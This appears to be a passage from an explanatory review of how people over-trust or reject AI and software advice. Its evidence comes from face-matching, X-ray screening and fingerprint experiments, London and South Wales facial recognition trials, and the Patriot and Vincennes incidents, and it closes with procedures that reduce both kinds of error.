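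The cadets' response to human advisers is a stronger reason for doubt. Cadets switched their answers 6.5 per cent of the time after advice from an algorithm and 6.1 per cent after advice from a human analyst, compared with 12.1 and 11.1 per cent for civilians. (The study's summary statistics give switching rates about twice as high, but with a similar ratio between the groups.) Cadets were about half as likely as civilians to change their minds, whoever advised them. Training about the weaknesses of AI should have affected their response to the algorithm more than their response to the analyst.

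Greater skill could explain this pattern. Cadets who could tell the aircraft apart had good reason to keep their first answers, while civilians who were close to guessing had little reason to prefer their own answers to anyone else's. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference between the groups. However, five practice rounds measure skill poorly, and chance would produce about two-thirds of the variation even in the cadets' scores. Adjusting for such a noisy measure leaves much of the real difference in skill unaccounted for, so the estimated effect of being at West Point includes the effect of that remaining difference.

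Effort is another possible explanation. Cadets answering a request from their course director may simply have tried harder than members of a survey panel. Someone who clicks through a survey without looking at the wings will do badly in practice and may change answers for no reason.

The surveys were also three years apart, which complicates the comparison. Kahn and colleagues argue that the task does not depend on technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little, but they also attribute part of the cadets' higher AI scores to the spread of AI tools since 2022. Civilians might also have been more cautious in 2025 if they had used a chatbot for two years and caught it making things up. The groups differed in composition too. The civilians came from nine countries, and 43 per cent of them were men, compared with 72 per cent of the cadets.

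One result does fit the idea that training helped. Cadets switched 8.5 per cent of the time when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6 per cent when they read that it was still in testing. Civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). West Point tries to teach cadets to consider how well a system has been tested, which could explain the difference, but so could more careful reading of the instructions.

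Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the result, because the researchers compared two groups once and did not test any training. They could test whether the teaching works by giving the task to cadets before and after a course on AI and comparing them with cadets who take the course later. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets had also not yet served as officers, so the study provides little evidence about professional experience.

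### Passport officers who use the software every day

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, a 2025 review of experiments on automation bias, counted nine that found the bias and four that did not. All four that found no bias tested specialists on tasks like those in their own work. Three of the nine also did this, and they found much weaker evidence of bias than the other six. The review suggests that many participants in the other experiments had no incentive to check the AI's recommendations. These results are a reason to test professionals, but they can't show that professionals are immune, because experiments with specialists tend to be small and can easily miss a real effect.

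*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) is the basic test of professionals on face searches. The researchers worked with the Australian Passport Office, whose software compares each new applicant's photograph with existing passport photographs to catch people applying under a second name. The software returns a list of the most similar faces, and an officer decides whether the applicant is among them.

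The researchers recreated this task with real passport photographs and a database of more than a million images. Each participant saw 180 applicants, with a list of eight candidates for each, and had 18 seconds per list to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was not among them. Half of the lists contained a photograph of the applicant taken, on average, six to ten years earlier.

| Group | People | Correct answers |
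|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Facial review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The review staff were passport officers with limited training who checked such lists as one of many duties. They did no better than people who had never used the software. Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50 per cent but missed every fraud.

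Among the review staff, who had worked at the passport office for between two months and 26 years, those with longer service were no more accurate. The examiners had spent less time there on average than the review staff, 4.3 years compared with 8.2, though two had many years of similar work elsewhere. Individual scores across the passport staff ranged from 20 to 85 per cent.

A likely reason is that the job gives staff practice without feedback. They checked about 60 lists a day, but an officer who misses a fraudulent applicant may never hear about it. Ng's 2024 doctoral thesis at Glasgow, *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*, reviews two later findings consistent with this. In one experiment, people with at least a year's experience of checking identity cards missed rare non-matching faces as often as anyone else. In another, both experienced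 and inexperienced reviewers raised more false alarms when candidate lists were longer.

Facial examiners are specialists who compare faces in detail, usually in suspected fraud or criminal cases, and some give evidence in court. Their advantage of about 20 points in White's experiment came mostly from choosing the wrong face less often. When the applicant was in the list, they picked somebody else about 20 percentage points less often than the other groups, but were just as likely to say wrongly that the applicant was not there. Examiners therefore seem better protected against accepting a lookalike than against overlooking a true match.

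It is unclear why the examiners were better. The passport office had no formal test for selecting them, but people who were good at the work may have been more likely to stay in it. Examiners also received more training, discussed cases with colleagues and got more feedback. The size of their advantage is also uncertain, because there were only seven of them.

The experiment measures how well people check the software's results rather than how far they defer to it. The researchers left similarity scores off the lists and shuffled the faces, so participants could not tell which candidate the software ranked highest. But the software made the task harder by finding the closest lookalikes among a million people. White and colleagues estimate that, in conditions like these, a system with a human operator is about half as accurate as tests of the software alone suggest.

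### Professionals with wrong AI labels

Ng tested deference more directly by comparing 28 face-matching professionals, 17 of them facial examiners, with 28 novices of similar age and the same mix of men and women. For each of 40 pairs of faces, participants gave an answer, saw a label from a supposed AI system and answered again. Half of the labels were wrong. Participants knew only that the system's reliability was unknown.

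| | Professionals | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the label was right | 95.4% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy when the label was wrong | 71.8% | 68.2% |
| Trust in right labels (0 to 100) | 55.4 | 71.7 |
| Trust in wrong labels (0 to 100) | 35.1 | 52.3 |

Professionals were clearly more accurate than novices when the label was right. When it was wrong, their lead shrank to 3.6 points, which could be due to chance. Professionals were 24 points less accurate with wrong labels than with right ones, and novices were 19 points less accurate. Expertise therefore did not make professionals less sensitive to the label.

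Professionals said they trusted the labels much less than novices did, and they changed their answers less often overall. But Ng found that both groups made harmful changes, from a right answer to a wrong one, at almost the same rate. For non-matching pairs the rates were 8.8 per cent for professionals and 9.4 per cent for novices, and for matching pairs they were 14.8 and 15.5 per cent. This similarity is surprising given the difference in stated trust, which was again a poor guide to behaviour.

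Both groups trusted wrong labels about 20 points less than right ones, so they had some sense of which labels to doubt. They also changed their answers more often when they had felt less confident, like the participants in Hua's experiment. A general willingness to trust technology predicted how much novices trusted the labels, but not how much professionals did. Professionals may have judged the labels more by looking at the faces, but they still accepted many of the wrong ones.

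The experiment was small, and besides the examiners, the professional group included three facial reviewers, two police investigators and six people in other roles. Professionals could have been several points better at resisting wrong labels without the experiment detecting it. The labels were also right only half the time, so the experiment can't show whether professionals make better use of a system that is nearly always right. With such a system, their lower trust might reduce their accuracy.

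Professional experience was also associated with distrust of the machine among the French aircrew, who preferred a human adviser to a machine with the same stated reliability. The two studies suggest that professionals may be more sceptical of AI in their stated views and preferences, but don't show that this scepticism arises when the AI is wrong.

### Do airport screeners follow an aid more than students do?

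In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) seem to have found the opposite of distrust. They asked 30 certified airport screeners and 31 students to look for guns and knives in 265 X-ray images, half of which contained one. They excluded one student from the analysis for performing poorly. Half of the remaining people in each group had an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. It never cleared a bag that held a weapon, but it sometimes raised a false alarm or marked the wrong object. Users could turn its warnings off.

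Screeners agreed with 76 per cent of the aid's alarms, compared with 58 per cent for students. Screeners also agreed more often than students when the aid reported no weapon. The researchers had expected students to follow the aid more, and they suggest that screeners were better at judging how reliable it was.

But agreement with the aid is poor evidence of reliance on it here too, because skilled screeners find more of the weapons even without it. The groups who worked without the aid show how much agreement skill alone would produce. The estimates in the next table are based on those groups' published d′ and c, and on the assumption that the aid made as many false alarms as misplaced marks.

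| | Screeners | Students |
|---|---|---|
| d′ without the aid | 2.29 | 1.15 |
| d′ with the aid | 2.33 | 1.49 |
| Agreement with alarms expected from skill alone | about 62% | about 41% |
| Actual agreement with alarms | 76% | 58% |
| Agreement with "no target" expected from skill alone | about 94% | about 89% |
| Actual agreement with "no target" | 96% | 88% |

By this rough calculation, the alarms raised agreement by about 14 points among screeners and 17 points among students. The aid influenced the two groups by similar amounts, and most of the apparent difference in compliance came from the screeners' ability to find weapons themselves. The figures also leave out three screeners who worked without the aid's warnings throughout. Including these three, who had rejected the aid entirely, would presumably have made the screeners look less compliant.

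The aid clearly improved the students' sensitivity but not the screeners'. It made the screeners readier to call a bag dangerous, with c falling from 0.43 to 0.17. They found about 84 per cent of weapons instead of 76, but wrongly stopped about 9 per cent of harmless bags instead of 6. Face-matching labels caused the same kind of shift in untrained volunteers. The shift may be worthwhile at an airport, where missing a weapon is much worse than searching a harmless bag.

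Chavaillaz and colleagues note that guns and knives are easy for trained screeners to recognise. An aid might help them more with bombs, which many missed in the experiments described earlier.

### Fingerprint examiners who did not know it was a test

Professionals who know that researchers are watching may check more carefully than usual. Dror and Wertheim (2011) avoided this problem in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* by adding test cases to the routine work of 23 qualified fingerprint examiners, who took them for real cases.

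Examiners often start from a partial or smudged print found at a crime scene. An automated fingerprint identification system, or AFIS, searches a database and returns a list of similar prints, ranked by similarity. The examiner compares each one with the crime-scene print and decides whether the result is a match, not a match or inconclusive. In the first experiment, each examiner received 160 crime-scene prints of medium or low quality, each with a list of 10 or 20 candidates. Half of the lists did not contain the true match. In the other half, the researchers put it at the top, in second or third place, or at or near the bottom.

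If examiners had relied heavily on the ranking, they should have missed more matches near the bottom, but a match's position made no reliable difference. Counting "inconclusive" as a miss, they missed about 27 per cent of matches overall. The rate was 26 per cent at the top, 28 per cent just below it, 31 per cent near the bottom and 26 per cent at the very bottom.

Examiners spent longer on a matching print when it was at the top of the list. In quick comparisons, they were more likely to miss the match if it was lower down, but this difference faded with longer comparisons. Dror and Wertheim take this as evidence that the ranking biased examiners who were working fast. It could also mean that examiners give less time to prints they expect to rule out.

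Later experiments in the same report gave mixed results. In the second, examiners missed more matches when the researchers shuffled the lists. In the third, position had no overall effect on misses, and the link with comparison time was reversed. Changing the similarity scores had no clear overall effect on misses in either experiment. The evidence that ranking causes missed matches is therefore weaker than the first experiment alone suggests.

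False identifications were rare but clustered near the top of the lists. In the first experiment, examiners wrongly declared a match 49 times in about 53,000 comparisons with non-matching prints. Up to 37 of these may have been clerical errors, because the examiner had marked more than one print in the same list as a match. The other 12 amount to about one per 300 lists.

This clustering might show that examiners trusted the software's first choice, or it might have occurred because the prints at the top were likely to be the most similar, and so the easiest to confuse with the true match. Dror and Wertheim reject the second explanation because some false identifications happened when the true match was further down the same list. This isn't conclusive, because an examiner could mistake a close lookalike for the match before reaching the right print. The second experiment supports their view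 a little, since errors clustered at the top even though the researchers had shuffled some of its lists. However, it produced only 31 false identifications across shuffled and unshuffled lists, too few to separate the effects of position and similarity with much confidence.

In this work, AFIS rankings influenced where experienced examiners spent their time and may have contributed to some false identifications, but the examiners did not simply accept the software's first choice. They missed many more true matches than they accepted false ones, as might be expected when a false identification could send someone to prison. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* presents the work as confirmation that AFIS rankings cause automation bias, which is a broader claim than the results support.

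The low rate of false identifications may not hold in real searches. The test database contained about 3,000 sets of fingerprints, while a national system may search tens of millions and find much closer lookalikes. Dror and Wertheim point to the investigation of the 2004 Madrid train bombings, in which a search of a very large database found a print remarkably similar to the one under investigation, and examiners wrongly concluded that both came from the same man.

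### The people nobody has tested

Recent studies confirm that facial examiners are skilled, but most test them without AI advice. Noyes (2025), in *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage*, found that 61 examiners and 39 professional teams outperformed untrained people when one face in each pair wore a mask. Labels had more influence on volunteers when masks hid part of the face, but Noyes's result does not show whether the same is true of examiners. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025) mathematically combined the answers of examiners, reviewers and other groups with those of an algorithm, so the algorithm could not influence anyone's answers.

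The same gap exists for super-recognisers, people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, whom some police forces recruit. Their own judgements should be right more often than most people's, but *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* reports no earlier research on whether outside information biases them. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the researchers suggest that people with exceptional ability may be the best choice for overseeing face-recognition software. They also suggest that professionals who use such software every day might trust it more than the study's volunteers did. They call for tests of both ideas.

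Italy's police use a system called SARI, which always returns 50 candidates from a database of more than 10 million images, each with a similarity percentage. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) recreated its display with help from the forensic police, but tested 180 untrained people rather than officers. They justify this partly by arguing that most operators are not experts in face matching. White's results for passport review staff make that reasonable as far as skill is concerned. But the volunteers had five seconds to memorise a face before searching for it and, unlike operators, had no experience of how often the software's first suggestion is right.

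## What happens when police officers and soldiers act on AI identifications?

Police officers and soldiers sometimes act on wrong identifications and sometimes dismiss right ones, much as people do in experiments. In early London trials of live facial recognition, police tried to stop people on at least 47 per cent of the software's wrong alerts. But their own rules, failing radios and the need to decide within seconds also made a stop more likely. Military accidents are similarly hard to interpret because crews were following orders and training as well as their screens, so a fatal mistake does not by itself show that the person who made it was biased.

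### Forty-two alerts in London

The Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed the last six trials from the control room and described them in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*. Officers there were to accept an alert if they thought the match was more likely right than wrong. If they accepted it, they radioed a description to colleagues nearby, who looked for the person and asked for proof of identity.

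The next table, compiled from the researchers' logs, leaves out four alerts that repeated an earlier one or came before officers were ready to respond.

| Trial | Alerts | Rejected | Stopped, match right | Stopped, match wrong | Lost in the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, June 2018 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, July 2018 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
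| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Romford, January 2019 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Romford, February 2019 | 15 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| All six | 42 | 16 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

If officers had applied their own standard well, more than half of the stops should have been correct, but only 8 of 22 were. This suggests that they accepted matches too readily, but the sample is small. If each stop had a 50% chance of being correct, eight or fewer of the 22 would be correct about one time in seven.

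Nobody checked the identities of people whose matches officers had rejected, so the share of wrong alerts that police acted on is uncertain. If all 16 rejections were correct, and the four people lost in the crowd really were on the watchlist, police acted on 14 of 30 wrong alerts, or 47 per cent. If either assumption is wrong, the figure is higher. For comparison, the untrained reviewers in Edakoth's experiment accepted 21 per cent of the hardest false matches, but they had good photographs, plenty of time and no alert to influence them.

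Police acted on all of the first seven alerts, six of which were wrong. The first match that officers rejected, in Soho, paired a passer-by with a much older woman on the watchlist. From then on, police acted on at least 8 of 24 wrong alerts, or 33 per cent. Fussey and Murray saw officers grow more confident in their own judgement, which may explain the improvement. However, the watchlist had also grown from a few hundred people to about two thousand, and some of the later alerts were easy to dismiss because the two faces differed in sex or ethnicity.

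The software's similarity scores could have helped officers tell correct alerts from wrong ones. The alert threshold was 0.55, and all nine wrong stops in Soho and Romford followed alerts with scores between 0.55 and 0.60. A threshold of 0.61 would have prevented all nine, along with two of the eight correct stops. Participants in Carragher and Hancock's experiment had overlooked the same pattern.

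### When either of two officers can order a stop

Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene". At Romford, for example, officers in the van adopted a policy of stopping the person whenever they disagreed about a match. Officers also sometimes radioed a description to colleagues on the street while still deliberating. Each time, those colleagues tried to stop the person, even if the officers in the van eventually decided the match was not credible.

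In the last trial, street officers carried handheld devices that received each alert at the same time as the control room. The devices also displayed matches that scored below the threshold. The force intended the devices partly as a second check, but street officers never turned down a stop that the control room wanted. On at least five occasions, street officers themselves decided to stop someone, and three of those five stops were wrong. Fussey and Murray write that the control room had already rejected all three wrong matches, although it appears from their log that the control room was too busy to consider one of them.

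Whether a second check reduces wrong stops depends on whether both officers must agree or either can order a stop. Suppose that two officers, judging independently, would each accept 30 per cent of wrong alerts and 80 per cent of right ones. If both must agree, police act on 9 per cent of wrong alerts and 64 per cent of right ones. If either can order a stop, they act on 51 per cent of wrong alerts and 96 per cent of right ones. The devices at Romford allowed either officer to order a stop. Police there acted on 33 per cent of wrong alerts after that first rejection, but would have acted on 21 per cent without the three wrong stops that street officers initiated.

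The same arrangement also let police act on correct matches that a colleague doubted. At Romford, street officers stopped and arrested a wanted person whose match officers in the van had judged not credible. In Soho, one officer jumped out of the van to stop someone while a colleague was concluding that the two faces differed too much in age. The identity check showed that the match was right. If the more sceptical officers had prevailed, police would have lost two of their eight confirmed matches, and an experimenter would have counted both rejections as algorithm aversion.

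Time pressure made careful comparison harder still. During the first Soho trial, an officer tried to radio a request to stop a man, found that neither the radio nor the tablets worked, and ran after him across Leicester Square. The officer decided almost instantly, with hardly any time to look at the images on the screen. When the researchers looked at them afterwards, they noticed that the man in the watchlist photograph had moles and the man on camera had none, and that their eyes were different colours.

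Officers also received mixed messages in briefings before they started. They were told never to treat an alert as sufficient proof of identity, but at one briefing an officer called the system "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system".

### Similar software in South Wales

In *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion in Digital Policing*, Fussey, Davies and Innes (2020) combined the London observations with a study of South Wales Police, which also used NEC software. They conclude that officers' deference to the software was "largely habitual", but acknowledge that some officers were sceptical. Habit does not fully explain the South Wales figures. During the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, the software raised 2,632 alerts, many of them caused by poor watchlist photographs, and officers judged only 78 credible. At the force's other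 events, officers accepted 80 of 268 alerts, or 30 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in London.

One difference was that London officers always settled disagreements by attempting a stop, while officers in South Wales did not. Another difference may have been the number of alerts. The second Stratford trial lasted ten hours and produced a single, incorrect alert, which officers accepted. Fussey and colleagues suggest that after hours of tedium, officers find a rare alert a relief and are inclined to act on it.

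Their South Wales figures fit that idea. At the five events with between 3 and 10 alerts, officers accepted 65 per cent of them. At the five with between 18 and 91, they accepted 25 per cent, and at the Champions League final 3 per cent. But when a system raises few alerts, those alerts may also be right more often, in which case officers should accept more of them. The published figures do not include the results of identity checks, so they do not show whether boredom or good judgement explains the difference.

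In South Wales, trainers told officers to ignore the similarity scores and concentrate on the faces. Officers often read the scores aloud anyway, and in several London cases a high score was the deciding factor in making a stop. Fussey and colleagues present this as officers handing their judgement over to the technology. Paying attention to the scores was probably sensible, given how well they separated correct stops from mistaken ones in London.

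### Far fewer false alerts

Live facial recognition now produces far fewer false alerts. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports the Metropolitan Police's figures for the year to September 2025: more than three million faces scanned, 962 arrests and ten false alerts. Even if every correct alert had led to an arrest, only about one alert in a hundred would have been false. An officer who accepted every alert would nearly always be right, which was far from true in 2018.

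Officers did not stop four of the ten people, and they spoke to each of the other six for less than five minutes. If officers let the four go because they had spotted the mistake, the human check caught 40 per cent of the errors. But some of the four may have disappeared into the crowd, as people did in the earlier trials. Ten alerts are also too few for a reliable estimate.

Eight of the ten people were black. The force said the imbalance was not statistically significant and the sample was very small. How surprising the imbalance is depends on who walked past the cameras and who was on the watchlists. If each false alert had a 40 per cent chance of involving a black person, eight or more out of ten would be black about once in 80 such years.

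In its April 2026 statement *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the Metropolitan Police reported 12 false alerts over the previous year, none of which led to an arrest. The force now uses a threshold of at least 0.60, typically 0.64. South Wales Police has gone several years without a false alert, according to a police statement quoted by Computer Weekly.

These figures come from the forces themselves, and they count false alerts but not correct alerts that officers wrongly dismiss. When an officer dismisses a correct alert, the wanted person walks away and nobody checks who it was, so a low count of false alerts doesn't measure how often officers make this mistake.

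Even when the false-alert rate is low, how much trust an alert deserves can depend on how many wanted people pass the camera. During a six-month pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). In another trial, railway police in London scanned more than 500,000 faces, made no arrests directly from facial recognition and had one false match, as Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. At one false alert per 300,000 faces, roughly the Metropolitan Police's rate, each trial would produce one or two false alerts. These would be a small share of the alerts in Croydon, where more than a hundred were correct, but could be most of the alerts an officer sees at a station where hardly any wanted people pass.

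Working in Croydon is also likely to encourage officers to trust live facial recognition. Police there made an arrest every 35 minutes on average, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. Officers who move from such a site to a quieter one may keep a level of trust that is no longer warranted, as the students did in Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment.

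The Metropolitan Police has also begun a trial of handheld facial recognition with 100 officers, according to the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch (2026). The same officer can decide to photograph someone, read the result and act on it. An officer who was already suspicious may then treat a match as confirmation, although the suspicion and the match could both be wrong.

### From a wrong match to the threat of arrest

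On 23 February 2024, cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer community worker, with a photograph of his brother, who was on a police watchlist. Officers stopped him, questioned him and asked him to prove his identity. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. This account comes from the High Court of Justice's press summary of *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026).

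The software's mistake was understandable, since brothers can look alike, and comparing the photographs again might not have revealed it. The officers did not treat the alert as proof, because they asked Thompson for evidence of who he was. But they left it to him to disprove the match, and he came close to being arrested because he refused one particular check. Similarly, in the 2018–19 trials, officers could arrest someone who refused a fingerprint scan and take them to a police station. An officer following that procedure could arrest the wrong person even while seriously doubting the match.

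Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy in court and lost in April 2026. The case concerned where, why and against whom police may use the cameras under a policy adopted in September 2024, after the stop, so the judges did not decide whether officers had handled Thompson's alert properly. Fussey and colleagues similarly criticised an earlier Court of Appeal ruling for examining officers' discretion over watchlists and locations but overlooking their discretion in confirming matches.

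A false match can also lead to an arrest for something else. The first alert in Soho in December 2018 matched a passer-by with the wrong person. A fingerprint scan then showed that the passer-by was wanted for a different offence, one that would not have justified a place on the watchlist. Police made an arrest, which may have been lawful despite the false match.

Police have wrongfully arrested people after face-recognition matches. SC Media mentions that campaigners have cited one such case, but it does not describe the steps between the match and the arrest, so readers cannot tell whether anyone checked the evidence.

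Those steps matter particularly in retrospective searches, because the suspect may not learn of the match until they are arrested. After a live alert, the person is standing in front of an officer and can often settle the question within minutes. Asking a witness to pick the suspect from a set of photographs adds less than it seems to, because the software chose the suspect for resembling the offender, and the same resemblance could mislead the witness. Phone records, an alibi or a tattoo that the offender lacked would be much better evidence, because they don't depend on how similar the two faces look.

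### Patriot crews and the order to trust the system

The US Army's Patriot missile system and the US Navy's AEGIS both track aircraft and missiles by radar, and both let the crew choose how much to automate. A crew can identify each contact itself, have the system identify it, have the system select threats for the crew to engage, or let the system fire unless someone intervenes. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and Navy taught their crews to use these systems in very different ways.

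Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. That default makes sense against ballistic missiles, which leave a crew very little time to decide. In Iraq in 2003, however, the fatal mistakes involved coalition aircraft that the system had misclassified. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and judged that the operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software did not suit the mission.

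Critics also blamed training that relied on rote drills instead of practice in difficult judgements. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had strengthened the crews' confidence. According to one assessment that Kahn and colleagues quote, crews had learned to favour "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. These incidents are the strongest evidence of a commission error, because the system would not have fired without that person's approval. But the Army had taught the operator that the system was reliable and that hesitation could be deadly. If the operator trusted the system too much, the Army was responsible for much of that trust. A naturally more sceptical operator might have made little difference with the same drills, the same display and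 the same few seconds to decide.

### Did the crew of the Vincennes reject the system's answer?

The USS Vincennes seems to be the opposite case. Its crew killed nearly 300 people when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the ship's AEGIS system had correctly identified as civilian. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system also showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft.

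The crew had reasons to expect an attack. The ship was already fighting Iranian vessels, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. An approaching aircraft would therefore have seemed threatening before anyone checked a display.

The West Point study describes the crew as rejecting the system's identification, which would make this algorithm aversion. But Kahn and colleagues write that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. People who misread a display under stress have not considered and rejected the system's identification, and may even believe they are following it. The shootdown is therefore good evidence that correct data on a screen may not influence a crew, but weaker evidence that this crew distrusted the system.

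Kahn and colleagues link the case to a Navy culture that favoured human decisions. They quote a training manual's warning that the equipment for telling friend from foe may malfunction. Under the manual, crews must assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct response arrives. The manual dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it can't have influenced the crew of the Vincennes, although earlier training may have been similar. The instruction also applies when the equipment gives no usable answer, which is different from preferring human judgement to a correct answer from the equipment.

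Comparing the two services shows how differently organisations can use similar machines, but it cannot establish that the Army's policy caused one kind of accident and the Navy's the other. The incidents happened 15 years apart in different wars, and both services have used their systems successfully for decades. To estimate the effect of policy, researchers would also need to know how often crews under each policy correctly accepted or overruled the system.

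### Why a field case rarely proves bias

Well-known cases are known because they went wrong, so they can show that a human check sometimes fails and how it failed, but not how often. For example, London police spoke to six of the ten people who set off false alerts. Someone who studied only those six would find that officers had acted on a wrong match every time. With the other four included, the figure is 60 per cent, and when correct alerts are also counted, acting on a match was right at least 99 times in 100.

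The selection of cases may also make automation bias look more common than algorithm aversion in police work, even if it is not. A person whom police wrongly stop can complain, talk to reporters or go to court, but when an officer dismisses a correct match, usually nobody finds out. The Vincennes crew's error is an exception. It came to light because so many people died and investigators could compare the crew's reports with what the system had shown.

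Another problem is that reliance on a machine can be deliberate policy. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who are instructed to keep their hands off the control stick during launches from aircraft carriers because the flight computer is more reliable and manual corrections make crashes more likely. If the computer failed and a pilot did nothing, the result would look like automation bias, but the pilot would have been obeying a sensible rule.

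The same events can also support different explanations. Kahn and colleagues treat the British Post Office scandal as a case of automation bias. A faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local post offices, and managers believed the software despite strong evidence against it. Kahn and colleagues also quote a researcher who called the scandal a "gross failure of management". Both descriptions could be true, since managers can believe a machine too readily and also fail to investigate complaints.

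Supervision is a current concern in policing too. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* that the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, audited five forces that use facial recognition and made 107 recommendations. If nobody reviews how officers judge alerts, a bad habit can spread through a team even when no individual is especially prone to bias.

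Investigators can attribute a mistake to an operator's bias only if they know what the operator believed, what evidence was available and whether the operator was free to refuse. The London observations sometimes come close to providing this information, because the researchers recorded what officers in the van thought before the stop. At Romford, some of those judging the match in the van correctly rejected it, but officers on the street made the stop anyway. It would therefore be wrong to blame the stop on the van officers trusting the software too much, though the street officers may have done so.

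Claims about AI targeting in Gaza and in the 2026 war with Iran need the same scrutiny. If a soldier approved a suggested target within seconds, the cause could be automation bias, a commander's demand for a certain number of strikes, or earlier checks by other people. The most useful evidence would be a record of every suggestion, including rejected ones, and of the time, information and orders each reviewer had.

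## Which procedures, displays and rules reduce both kinds of error?

Averaging the independent judgements of a skilled person and a good algorithm can reduce both kinds of error, and so can choosing reviewers who do well on face-matching tests. Letting software decide the clear cases may also work, but the most thorough test of that idea used fact-checking instead of identification. Warnings, explanations and rules that require a second confirmation tend to reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

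### Answering before seeing the advice

Kokje and colleagues suggest showing the AI's advice only after the reviewer has given a first answer, or only when the reviewer asks for it. A reviewer who has to answer first must look at the images instead of simply adopting the AI's label, which should reduce automation bias. But people may defend an answer once they have given it, and so reject more good advice.

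The evidence so far doesn't show that answering before seeing the advice has a large effect in either direction. The order of the readings made no detectable difference to radiologists' diagnoses. In face matching, Hua and colleagues' participants answered first, and the advice then closed about half of the gap between their accuracy and the system's. Carragher and Hancock's participants saw accurate labels together with the faces, and closed a third to a half of the gap. The photographs and viewing times differed, so this comparison is rough. Answering first doesn't fully protect people from wrong labels, since Ng's face-matching professionals answered first and still made harmful changes at rates of about 9 to 15 per cent.

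Advice on request works only if people know when they need it. In Hua's experiment, about a quarter of the answers people called "definite" were wrong, and someone who feels that sure has little reason to ask for help.

In live facial recognition, officers see a passer-by's face on the screen only when the software has declared a match, so they already know its answer. A police force could hide that answer by mixing in pairs of faces that scored below the threshold, much as airports insert images of weapons among X-rays of real bags, but officers would then have more pairs to check in the same few seconds.

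### Averaging independent judgements

Answering first also leaves a record of the reviewer's unaided judgment, which a computer can combine with the software's score. Phillips and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested this in 2018 with researchers from three universities. Neuroscience News' *Face Recognition Experts Perform Better with AI as Partners* reprints NIST's account and the study's abstract.

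In an experiment on face identification, averaging one facial examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's scores was more accurate than averaging two examiners' ratings. The 184 participants were 87 trained facial examiners and reviewers, 13 super-recognisers, 53 fingerprint examiners and 31 students. Each rated 20 very difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, and four algorithms scored the same pairs. Participants did not see each other's ratings or the algorithms' scores, so they had no advice to accept or reject. The experiment did not test the method in real casework.

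In an earlier experiment, people and algorithms judged faces separately, and their combined judgements were almost perfect. Fysh and Bindemann pointed out that an officer at a passport gate instead checks an answer the machine has already given.

In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips and a partly different team examined when averaging helps. They reanalysed the 20-pair test and an 84-pair test that 73 people had taken, 27 of them forensic examiners. They converted the machine's score to the human rating scale and took the simple average of the two. They measured accuracy as the chance that a matching pair gets a higher "same" rating than a non-matching pair, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

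| | 84-pair test | 20-pair test |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, paired at random | 0.946 | 0.874 |
| Machine alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Everyone averaged with the machine | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Only people close to the machine's accuracy averaged with it, machine alone for the rest | 0.969 | 0.975 |

Averaging a person's answers with the machine's helped more when their accuracy was closer to the machine's. On the 84-pair test, people could score up to about 0.09 below the machine and still improve the result, because they made different mistakes. People who scored lower than that usually made it worse. For about a quarter of the 73 people, the average did worse than the machine alone. On the 20-pair test, averaging everyone with the machine produced a lower mean score than using the machine alone.

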